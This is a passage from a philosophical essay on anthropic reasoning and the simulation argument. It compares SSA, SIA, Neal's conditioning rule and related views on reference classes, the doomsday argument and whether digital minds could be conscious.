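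The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suspects that experience depends on biological processes, such as the electrical oscillations that ions produce as they cross the membranes of neurons. On his view, a simulation would only represent these processes. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that the parts of a computer really do affect one another, and that a simulation could reproduce the pattern of the oscillations at some level of abstraction. The two disagree about which level matters for experience. Chalmers imagines engineers gradually replacing a person's neurons with artificial parts. He expects the person to keep behaving normally, without reporting that their experiences are fading, and takes this as a reason to think that experience doesn't require the low-level biology. But he accepts that biological views are still serious possibilities. If you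 give even 10% to conscious humanlike simulations being possible, and 10% to people creating many of them, you get a 1% credence that most humanlike beings are simulated.

Uncertainty about consciousness has a milder effect here than when only A and B are compared. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the digital minds in both B and C would be conscious. If the reference class contains all conscious observers, the chance that you are simulated is 20%. Your credence that digital minds are conscious, given that either B or C is actual, falls from 50% to 33%, whereas it fell to 0.1% when the only possible digital minds were openly digital. The inference that vast numbers of machines would lack experience therefore depends heavily on ruling out simulated people.

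The test of reasoning ability gives a different result. Suppose the simulated people in C and the digital minds in B all reason as well as we do and feel nothing. If your experience counts as evidence, being a conscious human has a probability of 1 in A and 1/1,001 in each of the others, so you should be 99.8% sure of A. If your evidence includes only what you can represent and reason from, the simulated people in C have the same evidence as you, and you are back to a 49.9% chance of being one of them. You would then have to take seriously that you might be wrong about having experiences.

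### What "like ours" hides

In *The Simulation Argument and the Reference Class Problem*, Franceschi (2016) argues that the simulation argument depends on an arbitrary choice of which simulated people to consider. He describes four kinds and asks what would follow if each kind greatly outnumbered biological humans.

| Kind of simulation | Are we probably among them? | Would we be deceived about what we are? |
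|---|---|---|
| people who do not know that they are simulated | yes | yes |
| people who know that they are simulated | no | no |
| imperfect simulations, whose scientists could discover the truth after some years | no | no |
| immersion, in which a person temporarily lives as a simulated character | yes, at times | no |

He thinks people who know they are simulated may be the most common kind, since deceiving simulated people about their nature might be unethical and sufficiently intelligent ones would find out anyway. Only the top row of the table is alarming, and he sees no objective reason to prefer it.

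But you do have a reason to set aside people who know that they are simulated when you ask which person you are, because you have no such knowledge. The chance that you are simulated then depends on how many simulated people don't know it. Suppose simulators create 100 trillion people and tell 99% of them the truth. The remaining trillion still outnumber the 100 billion humans by ten to one, so if this world is actual, the chance that you are simulated is 91%. With even odds between this world and A, the overall chance is 45% if the class includes only people who seem to themselves to be biological humans. If it includes all conscious observers, the chance drops to about 1%, because the 99 trillion people who know the truth make your ignorance improbable. People of Franceschi's second kind can therefore make it much less likely that you are simulated, but only if there are many of them and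 they belong in your class.

His other two kinds are harder to rule out. The inhabitants of an imperfect simulation have the same evidence as we do until their scientists discover the truth, and someone immersed in a simulated life believes it is their real one while it lasts. If you sample observer-moments, yours could be one from before the discovery or during the immersion.

In a footnote, Franceschi quotes a question from William Eckhardt, a critic of the doomsday argument. If you are simulated, are you a random simulated human, a random simulated hominid or a random conscious simulated being? Suppose C also contained 100 trillion simulated Neanderthals. You know that you are not one of them, so if this world is actual, the chance that you are simulated is still 99.9%. But if the reference class is hominids, only about half its members in this world would seem to themselves to be modern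 humans. If you started with even odds between this world and A, your credence in this world would then fall to 33%, whereas it would stay at 50% if the reference class were modern humans.

Even when you reason as a member of the class of people who seem to be modern humans, you leave out much of what you know. If a law required every simulated person to live under a green sky, seeing a blue one would show that you are not simulated. Now suppose there is no such law, but future historians cannot find out what you had for breakfast today, and no simulated person will ever have exactly your memories. By the same reasoning, your memory of breakfast would show that you are not simulated, which hardly anyone would accept.

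A defender of the simulation argument can reply that sky colour is linked to being simulated and breakfasts are not. Every simulated person remembers a particular breakfast, and if they all took it as evidence that they were not simulated, they would all be wrong. But people under green skies could make a similar mistake if they inferred from their own apparent history that simulated people always live under red skies. You could count them as being like you if you described yourself only as living early in a civilisation that expects to run simulations of a different kind. So applying the phrase "experiences like ours" involves an unstated decision about how much of your evidence to set aside. Bostrom concentrates on ancestor-simulations because the method is more solid there, and he is unsure whether any indifference principle applies to observer-moments that differ greatly from one another.

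A similar choice affects his suggestion that very prominent people may have an extra reason to think they are simulated. Simulators might run many partial simulations in which only the interesting people are conscious. Suppose C contained a thousand complete copies of human history and a million partial ones that feature a certain president. If the reference class is everyone who seems to be human, being that president is a thousand times as probable in C as in A, while being a particular janitor is equally probable in both. But if the president's class contains only people with the president's evidence, being president favours neither world.

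### Whether real perceivers have different evidence

Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, attacks the indifference principle itself. Your credence in having a property need not match the fraction of people who have it, since you may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and also know that you do. The principle looks plausible as a case of a general rule that the two should always match, so it loses that support.

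The rule still fails if it is restricted to properties you are unsure about. Weatherson imagines a woman who knows she has had an evening so peculiar that probably only one human has ever had one like it. He calls someone a "suman" if they are either a human who has had such an evening or a simulated person who has not. Almost nobody has had one, so if over 90% of people are simulated, about as many are sumans. If she matches her credence to both fractions, she must be at least 75% sure that she is a simulated person who has never had such an evening, which she knows to be false. He concludes that some difference between "simulated" and "suman" must explain why the rule works for one and not the other, and he does not think anyone has identified it.

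The rule might still govern your credences before you take your evidence into account. Bostrom's conclusion would then follow only if your evidence were equally probable whether or not you are simulated, and Weatherson gives reasons to doubt this. On some views, evidence includes the things you perceive, so someone who sees a real dagger has different evidence from a simulated person who seems to see one, even if neither can tell the difference. On a view he takes from W. V. O. Quine, evidence consists of the irritation of your sense organs, and a simulated person has no eyes to irritate. Weatherson thinks a person who believes that most humanlike beings are simulated may still be confident of being human without breaking any rule of reasoning.

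If he is right, the simulated people in C no longer belong to a biological human's shared-evidence class. If the class instead included all conscious observers, they would even have the same effect on your credences as the digital minds in B. If every human had evidence like "I really see a dagger" and no digital mind did, that evidence would have a probability of 1/1,001 in both B and C, and you would be 99.8% sure of A.

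Thomas (2021) reports in *Simulation Expectation* that Bostrom replied to Weatherson that illusions are everywhere in a world with a high proportion of simulated people, so nobody who knows they live in such a world can trust how things look. Chalmers supports this with an example of zoos in which nine out of ten zebras are holograms. If you know about the holograms, you should be 90% confident that you are looking at one, even if you are in front of a real zebra. Even philosophers who think your evidence includes the zebra itself can say that your knowledge of the holograms defeats that evidence. Chalmers notes that one of them thinks you still know it is a zebra, but she adds that your belief would be unreasonable. Chalmers also thinks that a table in a simulation is a real table, in which case seeing one does not show that you are outside a simulation.

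The reply works well if you know the proportion of holograms or simulated people. In the three worlds you are unsure of that proportion, and Weatherson's perceiver could treat a real dagger as a reason to reject C instead of distrusting it because of C. But the simulated people in C would be just as willing to reject C, and 99.9% of the people there who did so would be wrong.

### Whether simulated people can trust what they know about computers

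Someone who doubts their own senses in this way has a further problem. The case for large numbers of simulated people comes from physics and engineering, which also depend on observation. Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, argues that Bostrom cannot consistently accept all of these claims:

- scientific evidence supports claims about the physical limits of computation;
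- your evidence does not support any claim that bears on whether you are simulated, such as that you have two real human hands;
- you know the facts about your own body at least as well as you know the limits of computation.

We have no reason to expect vast numbers of simulated people without good evidence about computation. If your evidence shows that you have real hands, the indifference principle no longer applies. Bostrom would therefore have to say that we know more about the limits of computers than about our own hands.

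Bostrom answers that we can know two conditional claims: if we are simulated, almost everyone like us is simulated, and if we are not, our evidence about computers is reliable and his original reasoning applies. Birch rejects the first claim because the outside world might allow very few simulations. Simulating one person might take a computer the size of a galaxy, for example, so you could be simulated while most people were not.

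That leaves the weaker conclusion that either you are simulated or one of the three alternatives holds. Birch thinks this puts no limit on your credence that you are simulated. He changes the DNA example so that only people without the sequence receive reliable information about how common it is. You are told that 60% of people carry it. That figure is correct if you do not carry the sequence, but if you do, the true figure could be anything. He sees no reason why your credence that you carry it should be at least 60%.

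Birch points out that simulators could give one person the impression that powerful computers exist without building any virtual machine that is actually powerful. The computers a simulated person observes therefore need not set a lower bound on the power of real ones.

He allows an exception, taken from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose your exact experiences occur in both a brain and a computer, and the person with the brain has reliable evidence about physics. You cannot tell which of the two you are, but you can still trust your physics, because both have the same beliefs and those beliefs are true of the same world. This does not hold for simulated people whose lives are merely similar to ours, because their simulators may have given them a different physics.

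Birch's objection affects the prior, because someone who cannot trust any evidence about computers has no obvious reason to give C a probability as high as 1/3. It does not affect the calculation for A, B and C, in which the numbers are stipulated.

### Thomas's reconstruction

Thomas accepts that if we are simulated, we have little evidence about the proportion of simulated people. He therefore considers how many simulated people we should expect if we are not simulated, in which case our evidence about computers is generally reliable. His argument requires this number to be high only on average, not with certainty.

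His argument has three premises:

1. On the supposition that you are unsimulated, the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people in the reference class is high.
2. If you knew only that you were in the class and what the ratio was, your odds of being simulated should equal the ratio.
3. The rest of your evidence makes little difference to whether you are simulated or to the expected ratio.

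He provisionally takes the class to be people who live on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth. From the second premise he derives an inequality:

odds of being simulated ≥ expected ratio, supposing that you are unsimulated

In his example, on the supposition that you are unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that the class contains no simulated people and a 10% chance that it contains 100 for every unsimulated person. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Being unsimulated therefore gets a weight of 9 in the world without simulations and 1 in the world with them. By the second premise, being simulated must then have a weight of 100. The odds that you are simulated are 100 to 10, a probability of about 91%, even though large numbers of simulations seemed unlikely at the start.

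The choice of class creates a tension between the first and third premises. If the class contains only people with exactly your evidence, you have no further evidence that could make a difference, but you should expect few simulated people in the class. If it contains most people who have ever lived, the expected ratio may be high, but it leaves out much of what you know, which might matter. Thomas's hardest case is the fact that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless. Simulators would probably fake this, since making a universe look large takes less computation than simulating a large one. If the class includes only people whose universe really is vast and lifeless, few simulated people are in it. If the class leaves this fact out, the fact may be evidence that you are unsimulated. He tentatively answers that you know only that the universe looks vast, or that it would be unreasonable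 to rely on more than that.

Bostrom holds that if we created our own ancestor-simulations, we would have to conclude that we live in one, since doing so would be strong evidence against his other two alternatives. Thomas also disputes this, because most simulated worlds may not contain further simulations. Suppose people in one unsimulated world create 100 simulated worlds, people in each of those create 100 more, and all the worlds have equal populations. Before you look around, the odds that you are simulated are 10,100 to 1. If you then find that people in your world are running simulations, you are in the original world or one of the first 100, so the odds drop to 100 to 1. The discovery can still make you more confident that you are simulated if it convinces you that such simulations are possible, so its overall effect depends on what you believed before.

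The inequality also doesn't settle how to interpret an ordinary forecast. Suppose engineers tell you that A, B and C are equally likely. If you treat this forecast as conditional on your being unsimulated, the expected ratio is 1,000/3, or about 333, and the chance that you are simulated is at least 99.7%. With everyone who seems human in the class, SSA gave only 33.3%, because it applied the thirds before you considered which person you were. Under SSA, supposing that you are unsimulated lowers the probability of C relative to A and B by a factor of 1,001, because only 1 in 1,001 people in C is unsimulated. The expected ratio is then only about 0.5, so the odds that you are simulated are 1 to 2, which is again a 33.3% chance.

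Both calculations satisfy Thomas's inequality. His reading of a forecast about what our descendants will build is the more natural one, since the people making it assume that their own world is not simulated. But on that reading, your overall credence in C is 99.8%, which is so high only because C contains a thousand times as many people who might be you. SIA gives the same answer.

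## Rules that need no reference class

SIA makes you nearly certain that you live in world C, but it also removes the evidence that being human seemed to provide against world B.

Suppose that 10^11 humans build AI systems, which then kill them. Either the systems are conscious and spread until 10^50 of them have existed, or they have no experiences and humans are the only conscious beings there will ever be. You start with even odds, and you know that you are human. Under SSA, with a reference class of all conscious observers, the probability of being human is about 10^−39 if the systems are conscious and 1 if they are not. You should therefore be all but certain that they will feel nothing. Under SIA, the fact that you exist first multiplies the odds in favour of conscious AI by the ratio of the two populations, and this cancels the later penalty exactly:

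[(10^11 + 10^50) / 10^11] × [10^11 / (10^11 + 10^50)] = 1

You are back at even odds.

One way to defend this result is to imagine that both universes exist. Half of all humans live in each, so if every human follows a rule that makes them certain AI is unconscious, half of them are wrong. A user of SSA can reply that if both universes existed, the reference class would span them, and SSA would also give even odds. The two sides disagree about whether a universe that might have existed should count in the same way as one that does.

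### Why membership drops out

SIA multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the size of the reference class and SSA then divides by it, so the size cancels for any class that contains everyone who could have your evidence. As Tomasik points out in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, this leaves only the number of observers you cannot tell apart from yourself.

The philosopher Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority*, thinks this way of putting it concedes too much to SSA, since it makes SIA look like one wild swing that happens to balance another. He defines SIA without mentioning a class at all. You multiply the prior of each world by n, the number of observers in that world who have your evidence, and then rescale so that the credences add up to 1:

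P(world | your evidence) ∝ P(world) × n(world)

An AI system that knows it is an AI does not have your evidence, so it does not enter the calculation. It therefore doesn't matter whether the system is conscious, whether it can reason about which observer it is, or whether a billion conversations with it make one mind or a billion. Neal gives the example of bacteria, which outnumber humans by about 10^21 to one. Under SSA, you should divide your odds that bacteria are intelligent by that factor, because if they were, you would probably have been one. Under SIA, being human does not change the odds that bacteria are intelligent.

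SIA still counts observers who share your evidence. It therefore makes the dispute over openly digital minds irrelevant and the dispute over simulated people more important.

### The three worlds under SIA

Your evidence is that you seem to yourself to be a biological human. In worlds A and B, 100 billion people have that evidence, and in world C, 100.1 trillion do. With equal priors, the worlds get weights of 1, 1 and 1,001, so your credence is about 0.1% in A, 0.1% in B and 99.8% in C. The chance that you are simulated is 1,000/1,003, or 99.7%.

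If you set C aside, A and B remain equally likely, as SIA's defenders want. If you learn that you are not simulated, all three worlds return to their prior of 1/3, because each has 100 billion people you might be. SIA doesn't change forecasts about the future if you suppose that you are one of the original humans, but it makes that supposition very doubtful.

The size of the effect depends on the priors. If you had given C a prior of one in a thousand, SIA would bring you to about even odds. But the number of simulated people has no natural limit, and if C contained a million times as many, a prior of one in a billion would be enough for even odds.

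SIA also affects what you should believe about consciousness. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a program can have experiences, and that if it cannot, you could not be one of the simulated people in C. SIA then raises your credence that programs can have experiences to 99.7%. Under SSA with the consciousness test, considering 100 trillion openly digital minds lowered a similar credence to 0.1%. People who objected to learning about machine consciousness that way should have much the same objection here.

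### The doomsday argument

SIA cancels the doomsday argument in the same way. It multiplies the prior of each possible total of humans by that total, which undoes the update on your birth rank. In Bostrom's example, that update raised the credence in a total of 200 billion humans from 5% to 98%, but under SIA the credence stays at 5%. Exactly one person has your birth rank in each of the three futures used earlier (an early end, an AI succession and a long human future), so each future keeps its prior of 1/3.

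In *Is Many Likelier Than Few*, the astronomer Ćirković credits the idea to Dennis Dieks (1992) and the proof that the cancellation is exact to Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994). He accepts the proof but rejects SIA, as do many defenders of the doomsday argument.

SIA has its own gloomy forecast, however. We see no sign of alien civilisations spreading between the stars, so something, the "Great Filter", must stop nearly all planets from producing a civilisation that does so. If the filter comes after our stage of development, many more planets reach our stage, and more observers have evidence like ours. SIA therefore favours a filter that is still ahead of us. Xu examines this argument in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* and, as the title indicates, thinks the simulation hypothesis undercuts it. World C illustrates the connection. Under SIA, most of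 your credence goes to worlds crowded with simulated people, and only a civilisation that got past the filter could have built the computers to run them.

### Conditioning on all your memories

Neal reaches nearly the same results without SSA or SIA, which he thinks lack a convincing rationale. Under his rule, full non-indexical conditioning, you condition on everything you remember, even details like the name of your kindergarten teacher, but ignore the "indexical" information that these memories are yours. Your evidence is just that somebody in the universe has exactly these memories.

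He illustrates it with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally probable. You are one of them. You toss a coin three times and record heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that somebody recorded that sequence, 20 subjects are about seven times as probable as one. But the probability that some subject has your hair colour, your schooling, your taste in food and that sequence of tosses is tiny, and it grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of subjects. If you condition on all of this, 20 subjects are 20 times as probable as one. You get the same result by reasoning that a larger experiment was more likely to recruit you.

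The same reasoning applies to the three worlds. Before you take your memories into account, you cannot assume that human history includes somebody with exactly those memories. Each person who seems to be a biological human has the same tiny chance of having them. The openly digital minds in B cannot have them, because they remember being digital. So someone with your memories is as likely to exist in B as in A, and 1,001 times as likely to exist in C, as under SIA.

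Neal tests such rules by imagining "companions", observers of another kind who know everything you know. In his example, one theory says that Earth-like planets form only in a small part of the galaxy, and a rival theory says that they form everywhere. Suppose the small part is a tenth of the galaxy, nobody knows yet where in the galaxy the Sun lies, and a dozen intelligent beings made of plasma live in every star. The beings in the Sun notice that their star has an inhabited planet, which is ten times as probable if planets form everywhere, so they give the restrictive theory a credence of 1/11. Humans who use SSA with a reference class of planet-dwellers stay at 1/2, although they have the same information. The two groups agree if they share one reference class, but their answer then depends on how many beings live in each star, which should be irrelevant to where planets form. Under SIA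 or Neal's rule, everyone arrives at 1/11, however many beings there are. An AI assistant that has read all our astronomy is much like Neal's companions, though we can talk to it.

Neal's rule differs from SIA when several observers have identical memories. He sets that case aside because it would hardly ever happen by chance. He estimates that the observable universe could contain at most about 10^42 observers, while a human brain has at least 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of memories. But simulators could create observers with identical memories deliberately. If the simulated people in C are a thousand exact re-runs of the human history in C, they add no new sets of memories, so C is no more likely than A to contain someone with your memories.

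| Rule | A | B | C | Chance that you are simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, all conscious observers | 49.98% | 0.05% | 49.98% | 49.9% |
| SIA | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Neal's rule, simulated people with lives of their own | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Neal's rule, exact re-runs | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The last figure in the bottom row depends on dividing your credence equally among the people with your memories, which is not part of Neal's rule.

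Carlsmith thinks rules of this kind go wrong with exact copies. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people, identical except for their jackets. On heads, one jacket is red and nine are blue. On tails, all ten are red. You see that yours is red. Both SSA and SIA give heads a credence of 1/11. Rules without a reference class condition only on the fact that somebody sees a red jacket, which is true either way, so heads stays at 1/2. Using the minimal reference class leads to the same failure to learn from the jacket's color.

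### Density and simplicity

Tomasik objects to the idea of an observer. He sees consciousness as a label with no sharp boundary that brains attach to physical processes, and he asks whether a program that prints one of its own variables, or two mirrors facing each other, would count as an observer. He proposes that you treat what you perceive as a random chunk of all the physical stuff that exists, rather than treating yourself as a random observer. The evidence then favours worlds with a higher density of chunks like yours.

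His toy example uses strings of bits. You see three bits, 111. On one hypothesis, the universe consists of strings that contain 14 runs of three bits, one of which is 111. On the other, there are 13 runs, five of which are 111. The likelihoods are 1/14 and 5/13, so your observation favours the second hypothesis by a little over five to one.

If A, B and C contain equal amounts of matter and differ only in how much of it people have turned into computers, this rule agrees with SIA, because your perceptions are equally dense in A and B and about a thousand times denser in C. It also avoids the ordinary doomsday argument, since the amount of stuff does not change when a species dies out. But if two theories agree about life and one adds a vast lifeless region, the rule enormously favours the smaller universe. It even favours a universe that ends by collapsing over one that expands forever, which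 amounts to a doomsday argument for the universe as a whole.

In a 2015 update, Tomasik calls most of this reasoning partly confused. He now thinks that "you" are an algorithm and therefore all of its copies at once, so there is no credence to divide between being the original and being a simulation. The number of copies still affects what you should do, so Tomasik can act much as a believer in SIA would without accepting SIA. Suppose a coin that lands heads with probability 3/4 produces one copy of you on heads and two on tails, and every copy that guesses the toss correctly gains one unit of something you value. Guessing heads earns 0.75 on average, and guessing tails earns 0.5. Tails is the better guess only if the probability of heads is below 2/3, which is also when SIA makes tails more probable than heads. If you accept SIA and also count your copy's winnings as your own, you count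 the copies twice and guess tails when heads is better.

UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", weights observer-moments by simplicity. The weight of an observer-moment depends on the length of the shortest computer program that describes a world and then picks out that moment in it, and every extra bit halves the weight. Because the weights shrink so quickly, their sum can stay finite even in an infinite world. Adding openly digital minds to a world does not by itself reduce your weight, though any instructions needed to specify them do. The lengths of these programs depend on the programming language and cannot be calculated in general. The rule also favours some people for odd reasons. Tomasik points out, about a close relative of the rule, that you would be more likely to be George Washington than an obscure child born into slavery at about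 the same time, because Washington is easier to specify. He mentions a critic who replies that "president" is too complex a concept for a short program, but then the advantage goes to people whose position in some list is a round number.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's main reason for rejecting SIA is a thought experiment. Physicists have narrowed the options to two theories, one on which the universe contains a trillion observers and one on which it contains a trillion trillion. The evidence is evenly balanced, and they are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them they needn't run it, since the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely to be true. Even if the experiment favoured the smaller universe by a million to one, she would still consider the larger one a million times as probable.

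Anyone who accepts the figures for worlds A, B and C is in her position. If A or B is actual, all 100 billion humans who follow SIA are 99.7% sure that they are simulated, though none of them is.

Carlsmith concedes that this is a very bad result but offers some replies. The extra observers must have evidence like yours, or SIA gives them no weight. If both theories put Earth at the centre of a finite universe and disagree only about how many people live elsewhere and know that they do, SIA is neutral, and SSA is the rule that overrides the physicists. Few people should be completely sure of SIA, so someone who gives it 90% and SSA 10% might keep roughly 10% credence in the smaller universe once the experiments support it. He also thinks it is unfair to picture the philosopher losing bet after bet, because that would almost never happen if SIA is right.

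Neal distinguishes two versions of the problem. If the theories agree on the size of the universe and differ in how densely life fills it, he thinks the philosopher is right, since companions would agree with her. If they differ in size, he doubts that we have a sensible prior. Someone who preferred the small universe could propose a trillion separate universes like it to cancel the large universe's advantage, and it is unclear how much to penalise such a theory for inelegance.

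He does find one case troubling. In it, you use Newton's theory of gravity to calculate that the galaxy has a thousand Earth-like planets, then redo the calculation with Einstein's and get a billion. His rule makes the second answer a million times more credible than it was, even though you have not checked your work. His partial answer is that we know something about how densely life fills space, because we would probably have noticed if the galaxy were crowded with civilisations, so the rule cannot push every estimate upwards without limit.

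Ćirković calls SIA an ad hoc hypothesis. He accepts that we may prefer a simple theory that happens to imply many observers, but not that we may choose a theory because it implies many observers. He also argues that if only observers who could ever affect us count, SIA should lead us to expect no event horizons, because a horizon cuts off part of the universe. Astronomers have since found evidence for one. A defender of SIA can reject the restriction and count all observers. It is harder to call Neal's approach ad hoc, because he gets much the same results from the ordinary principle of using all your evidence.

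Brewer and colleagues think Neal's rule inherits the philosopher's presumption, so they add a sampling step. They multiply the probability that somebody with your memories exists by the probability that, out of all observers, you are that one. Somebody with your memories is equally likely to exist in A and B, but the probability that you are that observer is 1/(100 billion) in A and 1/(100.1 trillion) in B. This restores the full argument from being human, along with the need to decide who is an observer.

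### Carlsmith's case for SIA

Carlsmith defends SIA by arguing that SSA can be just as presumptuous, and he thinks SSA's version is worse because it can make you nearly certain how a fair coin will land tomorrow. Suppose officials will toss a fair coin and, if it lands heads, create 100 trillion simulated people who all remember waiting for the toss. Under SIA you should be 99.9% sure of heads, but nearly all of that credence is in the possibility that you are one of the simulated people and the toss is already over. If you are really waiting for it, the chance of heads is still 1/2. By contrast, when the minds to be built would be openly digital, SSA can make people confident of tails even though they know they are really waiting.

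His other complaints are that nobody has explained the reference class and that SSA gives importance to people you know you are not. In the two-room case, a man in Room 2 who dies the instant he is created lowers your credence in heads to 1/3, but a man the machine never finishes making leaves it at 1/2. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who adopts a rival to SIA must accept the doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions.

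SIA has awkward foundations too. Carlsmith pictures God reaching into a hat full of possible people who have your evidence, so that each further draw gives you another chance to exist. He finds the metaphysics suspicious, and the picture fails if the hat holds infinitely many people. He concludes only that SIA is better than SSA and that we should consider accepting the Presumptuous Philosopher's verdict. He hopes for a better theory but expects it to keep SIA's answer of 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, and he suspects that SIA's good results are hard to separate from its bad ones.

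### Infinite populations

Bostrom objected in 1998 that SIA makes you certain of an infinite universe if one is possible at all. A second problem is that SIA then gives little help in deciding which infinite universe you live in. Suppose the universe is infinite and its inhabited regions all look like world A, all look like B, or all look like C. Infinitely many people have your evidence in all three cases, so the ratio of 1,001 to 1 that favoured C disappears. Tomasik adds that some infinities are larger than others and none is the largest, so a believer in SIA should always expect a universe bigger than any particular infinite universe proposed.

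The natural fix is to compare how many people have your evidence per region instead of in total, which restores the factor of 1,001. But regions have to be measured in some unit, and Tomasik leaves open whether it should be volume, mass or computation. With equal volumes, A and B come out equal again. With equal amounts of computation, B is penalised for its digital minds' computing, and being human is again evidence against digital minds. Carlsmith thinks infinities also trouble SSA, though perhaps not quite as badly, and he regards SIA's implications for the actual world as unclear because of them.
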